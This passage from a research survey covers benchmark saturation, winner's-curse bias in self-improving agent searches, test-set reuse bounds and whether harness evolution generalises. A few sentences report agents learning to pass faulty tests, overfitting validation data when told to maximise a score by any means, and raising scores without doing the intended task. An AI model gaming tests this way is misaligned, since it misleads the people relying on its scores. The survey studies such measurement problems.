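The values of $V$, $W$ and $\rho$ are illustrative, but real data follow a similar pattern. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives thresholds of 11 points with neither method, 8 with either one, and 2–4 with both. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), Terminal-Bench already supplies the repeated runs because each agent on its leaderboard attempts every task five times. Extra runs cannot help if an agent always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other nine.

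Scores vary substantially between runs even on larger benchmarks. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

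### Ties that come from the scoring

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored existing results from eight benchmarks to find how many ties came from the tasks and how many from the scoring. They sorted the top ten agents on each benchmark into tiers, each consisting of a leader and the agents statistically indistinguishable from it.

The clearest case from Dong and colleagues is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with numerical scores. The benchmark's own scoring separates the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues instead passed any run that matched the median human contestant and failed the rest, all ten models fell into one tier, although nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant. Adding partial credit for runs below the median did not separate them. Adding credit for how far a run beat the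 median restored all three tiers, so the tasks could still separate the models, but pass/fail scoring had hidden the differences.

They propose a graded score for quantities such as speed. Let $J$ be the agent's result, $J_{\text{base}}$ a simple baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ a strong reference solution. If the result passes a basic validity check, its score is

$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right),$$

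and otherwise it is zero. If the reference doubles the baseline's speed, a program as fast as the reference scores 1, one that is four times as fast as the baseline scores 2, and one that is eight times as fast scores 3. The cap at 3 prevents a single task from dominating the average.

Some pass-or-fail benchmarks already measure how well an agent performs but report only whether it passed. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must speed up a database query, and the test measures the running time only to check it against a limit. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 tasks of this sort with four models and printed the measured values. Pass rates did not distinguish three of the models, but on a portfolio-optimisation task that all three always passed, one model's median speedup was 10.9-fold, while the other two matched the reference solution at about 1.3-fold.

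Graded scoring helps mainly where pass-or-fail scores are saturated. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring gave four tiers and graded scoring gave three. On SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code speed, pass-or-fail scoring gave four tiers and the official numerical score gave only one, because its average gives failed tasks so much weight. Many tasks also have no quantity to grade. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Dong and colleagues sampled do, because their tests check only whether a bug fix works.

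### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Some tests in SWE-bench, released in 2023, rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers reviewing each, and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links the benchmark to the company's assessments of how autonomously its models can act.

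By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. The tests for one problem imported a new function by name, so a correct fix failed unless the agent guessed that name. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve, an honest agent could score at most about 84%.

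Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 168 benchmarks, and the agent reported major faults in 25.7% of their tasks. Removing flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. That is probably an upper estimate of how much faulty tasks lower scores, because the agent may have flagged some tasks that were hard but sound, and removing those would also raise the average.

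The tests were also too lenient in places. Dong and colleagues used results from a stricter set of tests, which, for the median top-30 agent, rejected 17.7% of the solutions that had originally passed. With corrected scores, the group tied for first place shrank from 23 agents to five. The stricter tests therefore recovered some information, but they did not make any two neighbours in the ranking distinguishable.

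The leading agents had also come to solve mostly the same problems. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that the top ten agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 problems and all failed another 51, leaving 164 on which their results differed. Statistical tests could not distinguish any two agents ranked next to each other in the top 30. The same tests distinguished 14 of 23 such pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 problems and agents of much more varied ability. Broken tasks do not explain all 51 shared failures. Before any of these agents existed, human reviewers had estimated that a third of the 51 would take an engineer more than an hour, and they had rated the problems that all ten agents solved as much easier.

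Contamination made the remaining progress harder to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that were judged nearly impossible in the audit. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the problem didn't specify and correctly placed it in a later release of the software. To look for a broader effect, Liu and colleagues tested whether agents did better on older problems, which have had more time to leak, and found no such advantage. Age is a rough proxy for exposure, so this result does not contradict the direct evidence of memorised answers, but it suggests that leaks alone did not produce the ties.

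OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, and Dong and colleagues found that the last major model release to include it came in April 2026.

### When a saturated test guides the search

A saturated benchmark only makes a finished system's score uninformative, but a self-improving agent also uses the benchmark to choose between its own versions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for choosing parents, an agent that scores 50% gets 32% more weight than one that scores 45%, if both have the same number of children. Under the same condition, an agent that scores 95% gets only 0.7% more weight than one that scores 90%, so the search can barely favour the better agent, even if both scores are exact.

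Benchmark scores are rarely exact. Suppose one version's true success rate is 90% and its child's is 92%. If each attempts 89 tasks once, and the search keeps the higher-scoring version and settles ties by coin toss, it picks the child about 68% of the time, assuming the results are independent. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used 36 tasks to guide its search on Terminal-Bench. With that many, one task is worth 2.8 percentage points, more than the difference between the two versions, and the search picks the child about 62% of the time.

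Saturation also leaves the search fewer failures to learn from. An agent that solves 90% of 60 tasks has six left to solve. If several of the six have faulty tests, the agent will put its effort into learning to pass those tests.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether noise stops searches from recognising improvements. The researchers generated 100 candidate "skills" (written instructions for an agent) and ran each one 16 times on ten new Terminal-Bench tasks. A randomly chosen skill succeeded 49.2% of the time, while choosing the highest-scoring skill for each task gave 61.8%. Most of that difference is luck, because the best of 100 noisy results looks good even if all the skills are equal. About 3.3 points remained after they allowed for this, so some skills really were better. They then tested common selection methods on another pool of 100 skills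 and 11 tasks. A single run per task identified the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models acting as judges did no better.

These agents were solving about half of their tasks, so noise can hide a search's improvements long before it runs out of unsolved tasks. This result applies to small improvements, since a 20-point gain would have been easy to see. But some of the large gains that searches find come from faults in the grading. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the evaluations behind a set of large reported gains, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

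Scores can level off before a benchmark is saturated. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), agents repeatedly revise a model's training data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, four agents started at 56–65% and gained a median of only 4 points. Roughly a third of the questions remained unsolved, so a shortage of tasks does not explain the small gain.

### Harder tasks, graded scores and cost

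The usual response to saturation is a harder benchmark. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, and the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. This was possible because some tests were too weak to catch incomplete fixes.

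Raising the pass mark on existing tasks has a different drawback, since weaker models may all score zero. Dong and colleagues tried this on ALE-Bench by requiring models to match the contest winner instead of the median human. The new mark split the ten best recent models into two tiers, but 89% of the models from before 2026 scored zero on every task. A self-improving agent may cross that whole range in one run, from a seed that would score zero under the new mark to a descendant that would pass every task under the old one. The graded score could rank both the older and the newer models.

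Adding tasks to a benchmark helps distinguish agents only if they perform differently on those tasks. Liu and colleagues calculated that distinguishing a typical pair of adjacently ranked agents at the top of SWE-bench Verified would take about 26,000 problems like the existing ones. About 900 would be enough if one agent solved 60% of the problems that only one of the two solved. Removing the problems that every agent solves makes the gaps between scores look bigger but adds no information, because those problems don't affect a task-by-task comparison.

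New tasks also make old scores hard to compare with new ones. Dong and colleagues suggest keeping anchors, which are reference results or agents that stay the same across benchmark versions. They divided ALE-Bench into an "old" half and a harder "new" half and used three reference agents to link the scores. This method came within 1–3 points of the accuracy of re-running every old model.

Cost can distinguish agents whose pass rates are tied. Six of the top ten agents on Terminal-Bench published their token use (the amount of text their models processed), and their median use per run varied by a factor of 7.3. Among the four with standard prices, the median cost ranged from \$0.44 to \$2.47 per run. A search could therefore keep improving efficiency after its pass rate levelled off. That would make the agent cheaper but not necessarily more capable, so Dong and colleagues report cost separately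 from quality. When they combined cost and quality into one score for ALE-Bench, models with higher human-style contest ratings tended to rank lower.

Developers can address most causes of saturation and still use a fixed test. They can correct a faulty test, grade results more finely, add tasks or run each task more often, then hold the improved version constant for every agent they compare. Exhaustion is different, because a fixed set of tasks with a maximum score cannot register improvement beyond that maximum. Graded scoring only postpones this, though perhaps for a long time if the best possible solution is far better than current ones. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can also be good news, since leading systems that all pass a sound test may have mastered the task. A developer who needs an agent for exactly those tasks can stop there, but one searching for better versions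 needs tasks that the current best agent fails or could do better.

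## Selecting agents on the test that scores them

When a search keeps its best-scoring version, that version's score tends to overstate how good it is, even on a benchmark with plenty of unsolved tasks. A version can come first because it is better than the others or because it was luckier, and the winning score includes any luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### Why the best of many versions looks too good

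Suppose a search produces 100 versions of an agent, and each attempts 100 tasks with a 50% chance of solving any given one. Each version's score has a standard error of 5 points, so most scores fall between 40% and 60%, but the highest score will be about 62.5% on average. A developer who compares that winner with a seed agent at 50% will see a gain of about 12 points, although the winner is no better than the seed. On 100 new tasks, the winner would average 50%.

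More generally, if $K$ equally good versions have independent errors with standard error $e$, the best score exceeds the true pass rate by about $\kappa_K e$, where $\kappa_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ standard normal draws. $\kappa_K$ is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, so the bias grows slowly as the search gets longer. It shrinks faster as tasks are added. If each of the 100 versions attempted 10,000 tasks, the winner's score would average only about 51.3%.

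In a real search, some versions are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this case by letting the true pass rates vary with standard deviation $s$. The winner's score then overstates its true pass rate by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2},$$

where $h^2$ is the share of the winner's lead over the average version that is real. If $s$ and $e$ are both 5 points and the average version solves 50% of tasks, the best of 100 will score about 68% and have a true pass rate of about 59%. Selection has found a better agent, but half of its apparent lead is luck. The error $e$ includes only luck that differs between versions. An easy batch of tasks raises every score and doesn't affect which version wins.

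Many self-improvement loops also discard any change that scores worse than the current version. This filter adds to the bias when most changes are harmful. A change that actually lowers the pass rate by one standard error has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement, and when it does, its apparent gain averages about half a standard error.

Hu and Tang measured the overall effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each generation produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of selection items. The loops reused this set for up to 20 generations, and Hu and Tang measured accuracy independently on 600 held-out items. The final score overstated held-out accuracy by 13–20 points with 16 selection items, depending on the task and model, and by 1–5 points with 256. On a task of classifying bank customers'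 questions, the loops with 16 items raised their own scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

A larger selection set sometimes produced better instructions as well as less inflated scores. On another classification task, the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256. On grade-school mathematics problems, the gain didn't rise detectably. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not beat the simple rule over whole runs, possibly because a lucky version keeps its inflated score, which the next version has to beat even under the simple rule.

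The same bias appeared in GEPA, a widely used program for optimising prompts. With 16 validation items, the scores GEPA uses to choose between prompts showed an improvement of 18.8 points on the banking task, but the held-out improvement was 1.2 points. Its creators' published results are from separate test sets.

### How often a test set can be reused

How much a developer can trust a reused test depends on whether earlier scores influenced later versions. If the developer writes all $k$ versions before seeing any scores, a standard bound applies. For a test of $n$ randomly drawn tasks,

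$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

By this bound, about 1,660 tasks are enough to be 95% confident that the scores of 100 versions are all within 5 points of their true values. For a million versions, only about 3,500 tasks are enough, because the probability of a large error falls exponentially with the number of tasks.

A self-improving agent violates the assumption behind this bound, because each version depends on the scores of earlier ones. Each score gives a little information about the particular tasks in the test, and a search can build that information into the next version. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated competition in which the hidden answers were random. An analyst submitted random guesses and combined them using only the returned scores. The combined submission scored above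 chance on the 4,000 answers used for the leaderboard but at chance on 8,000 others. When the test returns exact scores, this error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with only $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ for versions fixed in advance.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, asked how many such adaptive queries a test set can answer accurately. A query here is a request for an average, such as a version's pass rate. For a fixed error tolerance, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limits are:

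| How queries arise and how the test answers them | Accurate answers from $n$ tasks |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact scores | Exponentially many in $n$ |
| Adaptive, exact scores | About $n$ |
| Adaptive, random noise added to each score | About $n^2$ |
| Adaptive, noise coordinated by a very slow algorithm | Nearly exponentially many in $n$ |

Adding noise helps because it hides the effect of any single task, so a search can't tune itself to that task, while the average over all tasks remains visible. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, no fast algorithm can do much better than $n^2$. Fewer rounds of feedback also help. One of Dwork and colleagues' methods needs a number of tasks proportional to the number of rounds, so it needs fewer tasks for 80 versions in two batches than for 80 versions that each respond to the last. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout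 Reuse* (2015) extends the approach to a "reusable holdout", a test set that an analyst can consult only through an algorithm that limits how much it reveals about the set.

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, limits feedback without adding noise. It releases a submission's score, rounded, only if that score beats the best so far by at least a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the analyst learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. With a margin of 2 points, the best score can improve at most about 50 times, however many submissions arrive. This leaves relatively few possible sequences of feedback, so the bound for versions fixed in advance can cover them all.

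With a suitable margin, the error in the leading score is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Going from $k = 100$ to $k = 10{,}000$ submissions on $n = 1{,}000$ tasks raises this bound by only about 12%. But the Ladder gives accurate scores only for the leader. This would suit a search that always builds on its best version, but the Darwin Gödel Machine also needs scores for the weaker agents in its archive.

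These guarantees are loose for the small tests used in agent research. With 89 tasks and 80 versions fixed in advance, the standard bound allows errors of up to 21 points, and the guarantees for adaptive searches are weaker. Typical errors may be much smaller, because the bounds cover the worst case. But the bounds apply only when the search has access only to scores, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's failure logs and private tests provide far more information about each task.

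### Harness evolution compared with repeated attempts

Evolving a harness on a benchmark means attempting its tasks many times, and agents solve more tasks when they get more attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, therefore compared harness evolution with methods that spend the same number of attempts directly on the tasks. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision of the 89-task benchmark that repairs 28 of its tasks, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The initial harness was minimal, with a command shell as its only tool. Each of four methods had a budget of five attempts per task:

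- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts and submits one of them.
- **Sequential refinement** gives the agent a summary of its previous attempt before each new one.
- **Harness evolution** tries five successive versions of one harness on all the tasks. After each round, a second agent studies the results and rewrites the harness.
- **Harness scaling** keeps a separate harness for each task and revises it after every attempt.

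In one condition, the methods had no access to the benchmark's tests. When attempts ran in parallel, the model chose among them, and the other methods used their latest attempt or harness. In the other condition, the methods used the tests for feedback and to identify successful attempts. The table gives average pass rates over two runs. The first column covers all three models, and the others cover only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

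| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 72.9% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 84.3% | 91.8% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 75.8% | 86.2% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 82.6% | 89.3% |

Without tests, the evolved harness scored slightly lower than the initial one. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, which suggests that a model's own judgement of its attempts is a poor guide for rewriting a harness.

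With tests, parallel sampling beat harness evolution by about 10 points at pass@1, but this comparison favors parallel sampling because the tests had already picked out a successful attempt wherever it produced one. That is also why its pass@1 and pass@5 are identical. When both methods get credit for any success in five attempts, both score about 86%, so evolving the harness had no detectable benefit beyond that of trying five times. Sequential refinement did better than both at pass@5, so information about earlier failures was useful, but the agents gained more by using it to revise their solutions than to revise a shared harness.

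One could still defend harness evolution as a way to produce something reusable. Parallel sampling needs five attempts at every future task and a way to recognise the right one, whereas a better harness would help on the first attempt. Wang and colleagues tested this by splitting the benchmark into 45 training, 10 validation and 34 test tasks. They evolved the harness on the training tasks with test feedback, chose a version by its validation score, and measured pass@1 on the test tasks.

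| Model | Initial harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting to the training tasks. The result is good evidence against a large reusable gain but weaker evidence of overfitting. When the search and the final scoring used the same tasks, harness evolution had raised pass@1 by only about 3 points, so there was little gain that could fail to transfer. With 34 test tasks and two runs, one changed result moves a model's score by about 1.5 points, more than any difference in the table. Ten validation tasks are too few to choose reliably among five harnesses, so the search may have produced a better harness and then failed to select it.

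The edits give some support to the overfitting explanation. In harness scaling, many edits stored facts about a single task, such as which version of a program to install before building a particular compiler. Such a note helps when the agent sees that task again, but almost nowhere else. The edits in harness evolution were often more general, such as reminders to produce output early or checks that blocked the agent from finishing without its required files. These seem reasonable, but they did not help with the hardest tasks, where the model's reasoning was probably the limit.

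Doubling the budget to ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results. The evolved harness scored 63.0% on the test tasks, and the initial one scored 63.3%. When tests were available, harness scaling narrowly led at pass@10, with 94.4% to sequential refinement's 93.1%. These results all come from one benchmark and one evolution method, with that method's search for outside harnesses switched off, so other methods could do better.

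Other comparisons show how much the choice of baseline matters. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that noisy evaluations led automated searches to choose harnesses that performed worse than a simple majority vote over several answers. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* compared improvement procedures while holding the budget, data and evaluation fixed. GPT-5.5 did better in 12 of 14 comparisons when it organised its own search than when it followed a prescribed procedure. A control in which GPT-5.5 made one revision without trying any tasks did not account for the gains, so feedback from the tasks contributed in that case.

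### Revising the harness during a game

Harness revision was much more successful on games. Wang and colleagues suggest that a better harness can add little on Terminal-Bench because a model with a command shell can already solve most of the tasks within its ability. They therefore turned to the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game. Its score depended on how many levels it completed and how efficiently, compared with people.

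The agents in the main comparison started from VISTA, an existing harness for visual games, with its memory switched off. One agent kept this harness fixed and could only revise its strategy. A second could also write notes to memory, and a third could write notes, tools, skills (stored instructions) and hooks (rules that run automatically after certain events).

| Harness during play | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
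|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Agent can revise its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent can revise the full harness | 77.5 | 38.2 |

These gains were spread across most of the games. With Claude Opus 4.8, full revision scored higher than the fixed harness on 19 of the 25 games and lower on four. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it scored higher on 18 and lower on six.

The most useful additions were tools. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 per game and used them 132 times, while GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 20 and used them 197 times. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols that it kept misreading. With memory alone, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

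Harness revision also helped on five longer games from *EdgeBench*, where each agent had 12 hours per game. The average best score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The fixed harnesses were the commercial ones Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, so the agents were improving on strong starting points.

The game results and the Terminal-Bench results measure different things. In the games, the agent adapts its harness to the same game that determines its score. A tool for matching one game's symbols legitimately counts toward that score, as a human player's notes would, because the test measures how well the agent can master an unfamiliar game within a limited number of actions. This is close to adaptive capability as defined earlier. But the experiment never tested a revised harness on a different game, so it provides no evidence that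 the revised design is reusable. Researchers could test this by letting the agent revise its harness on some games, freezing the result, and comparing it with the original on the rest.

### When reuse does little harm

Dwork and colleagues cited machine-learning competitions on Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test set causes overfitting. Two studies from 2019 found much less overfitting than this would suggest.

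Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Researchers had tuned models on the old sets for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3–15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11–14 points on the new ImageNet images, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point of improvement on the old tests corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If later models had succeeded by fitting the old tests, their gains should have shrunk on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Their data could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

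Kaggle offered a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the contest, and the private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. Even among the leading submissions, any overfitting typically amounted to less than 1 point of accuracy. The few competitions with large gaps mostly had very small test sets or non-random splits. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting through reuse.

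Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for such results. Researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are following something like the Ladder, so they learn little about the test itself.

Whether this reassurance extends to automated search depends more on the size of the test and the kind of feedback than on the number of queries. One Kaggle competition had 35,000 submissions and showed little overfitting, but its public test set contained about 249,000 examples. If 1,000 versions all have a true pass rate of 50% and their errors are independent, the highest score would typically exceed the true rate by about 1.6 percentage points on a test of 10,000 tasks and about 17 points on a test of 89.

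In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested the effect of feedback on agents based on Claude Opus. The agents developed machine-learning models for eight datasets, most of which had at least 5,000 validation examples, and saw only a score for each model they submitted. After up to several hundred attempts, validation scores still closely tracked scores on held-out data. In a second experiment, the agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best, and they did at least as well. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 recorded improvements had validation results more than 10% better than their held-out results.

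They also devised a check for overfitting. One agent summarises a successful strategy in at most a few dozen words, and a fresh agent tries to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data alone. This usually works for a sound strategy, but the summary is too short to hold details fitted to the validation examples. The check caught all 38 cases of overfitting and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 improvements.

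Self-improving coding agents often work in less favourable conditions, with tens or hundreds of tasks and detailed records of each failure. For a search limited to 50 submissions and seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues' general bound on the final score's error is 4.7 points with 5,000 validation examples and 35 points with 89.

Evidence from other automated searches is mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that over-optimising the validation score did no harm in about 60% of runs that automatically tuned a model's settings. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised medal rates by 9–13 points. That difference probably overstates the harm from selecting on validation scores, because choosing the highest test score also favours submissions that scored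 well by luck. Agents also sometimes raise a score without doing the intended task, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measures this separately from performance on held-out benchmarks.

A small set of held-out tasks can correct much of the bias with few extra evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions from each loop on 64 items that the search had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items used to score its candidates. The held-out scores removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size can still hide a real improvement, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take several hundred held-out items.

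## Generalisation and adaptation to one environment

A gain on held-out tasks from the same benchmark is good evidence that an agent has done more than memorise answers. But those tasks usually share the training tasks' tools, rules and file layouts, so an agent can pass them using knowledge that doesn't apply elsewhere. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a claim that an improvement "generalises" unless they know what changed between learning and testing.

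### What changes between learning and testing

Suppose an agent has improved by handling customer requests for one bank. A tester could change at least five things:

| Step | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | The requests | Other customers of the same bank |
| New layouts or parameters | Details of the environment | Different fees and account limits |
| New environment of the same kind | Tools, data and policies | Customer service for an online shop |
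| New domain | The kind of work | Repairing software |
| Changed rule | A relation the agent relied on | The bank reverses the order of two required steps |

The first four steps are ordered roughly by increasing distance from the training tasks. A rule can also change while the agent stays in the same environment, and knowledge that used to help may then do harm.

Transfer is measured by comparing the evolved agent's gain over the seed agent in each environment, since raw scores also depend on how hard the tasks are. Suppose the seed agent scores 60% at the bank and 40% at the shop, and the agent evolved at the bank scores 70% and 50%. The whole 10-point gain carried over, and the evolved agent scores lower at the shop only because the tasks there are harder. If it had gained 10 points at the bank and nothing at the shop, its adaptation would be specific to the bank.

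Reinforcement-learning researchers faced this problem before language-model agents existed. They often trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, so an agent could appear skilled by memorising them. In 2018, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. Agents scored worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and some gap remained even with thousands of training levels. Procgen extended the approach to 16 games a year later.

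Both benchmarks mainly test generalisation to new layouts. CoinRun's coin always sits at the far end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported that when the coin was somewhere else, agents that coped well with new levels tended to run past it to the end, so they had generalised to new layouts but not to a changed rule.

### Four hard cases

A stored answer does not generalise, because it helps only with the task it came from. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 93 skills that their system had written after failed terminal tasks, looking for stored answers, and found no task-specific values in any of them.

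A true fact about one website is harder to classify. An agent might learn that a travel site's date field puts the day before the month. This helps with every booking on that site but could cause wrong bookings on another. Calling this overfitting would be odd, since the fact is correct and the agent learned it from experience. But the fact applies narrowly, so the agent should also store where it applies.

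The habit of checking one's work seems very general, but an agent can carry it over to a new task without knowing what to check. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a note about writing quick tests, drawn from programming-contest problems, helped an agent fix a bug in a large software project. But Kim and colleagues also found agents that ran superficial checks, took the results as proof and missed the actual requirements.

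A tool written for one interface has the narrowest use, but the practice behind it may apply more widely. In one banking task from *Beneath the Surface*, the seed agent kept failing because it went through a generic tool wrapper. An evolved agent called the available lookup tool directly, and successes rose from one in eight attempts to five in eight. That fix doesn't help in a system without the same lookup tool, though looking for a more direct interface could still be useful there.

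### When an agent should adapt to one environment

A company that deploys an agent wants it to learn the company's own policies, file formats and database quirks, just as it would want a new employee to. The relevant test is therefore how well the agent does new tasks in the same environment. The company loses nothing if this knowledge doesn't transfer elsewhere.

What an agent learns about one environment becomes a defect when the agent applies it where it doesn't hold or keeps applying it after the environment has changed. Even when the agent applies it correctly, such learning can undermine claims about the agent. For example, a developer who reports that self-improvement made an agent "better at coding" is wrong if the gain depends on the layout of a few projects.

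Carrying knowledge into a new environment is also different from learning quickly there. An agent with high adaptive capability could bring no useful knowledge with it and still master each new environment within a few tasks. To measure this capability, a tester has to let the agent keep learning in the new environment and compare its progress with the seed agent's. Most transfer experiments freeze the agent first, so they measure only what it carries over.

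### Sixteen runs of harness evolution

*Beneath the Surface* provides the widest comparison of these steps for harness evolution. Its 16 final agents appeared earlier as parents. Each came from a single run of one improvement method (AHE, HyperAgents, A-Evolve or GEPA) with one harness on one benchmark, either a set of 97 banking-service tasks or Terminal-Bench 2. Wang and colleagues gave every final agent and its seed eight attempts at each task in that benchmark. Reliability is the average success rate, and coverage is pass@8, the share of tasks solved at least once.

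Overall reliability rose in 11 of the 16 runs, and reliability on held-out tasks rose in 10. Held-out reliability rose in seven of the eight runs with AHE and HyperAgents, which focus on engineering the agent's code and improvement machinery. A-Evolve and GEPA, which distil lessons from past attempts, raised it in three of the four runs where they could edit the harness's source code, but in none of the four where they could change only outer parts such as prompts.

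The sizes of these gains are easy to misread, because the published figures give each group's contribution to the overall change. Dividing by the group's share of the tasks gives the average change in reliability within each group, in percentage points:

| Tasks | Eight banking runs | Eight terminal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | +2.6 | +2.9 |
| Validation | +4.0 | −3.0 |
| Held-out, same benchmark | +1.1 | +2.1 |
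| New benchmark | +0.3 | −0.5 |

The gains shrink from the training tasks to the held-out tasks and average about zero on new benchmarks. The validation row shows how noisy results are for groups of about 20 tasks. All four terminal runs with the more restricted harness lost reliability on the validation tasks, possibly because their shared seed agent had done well on those tasks by chance.

Each of the 16 final agents also solved some tasks that its seed had never solved and failed others that its seed had solved. Gains ranged from one to 15 tasks and losses from two to ten. Wang and colleagues conclude that harness evolution redistributes success, but some of this turnover would occur even if the agent had not changed. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. In two rounds of eight attempts, the same agent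 would therefore solve the task in one round but not the other almost half the time. Yu and colleagues observed a similar effect when they re-ran an unchanged agent, which failed at least once on 25.9% of the tasks it had solved on every attempt in the first run.

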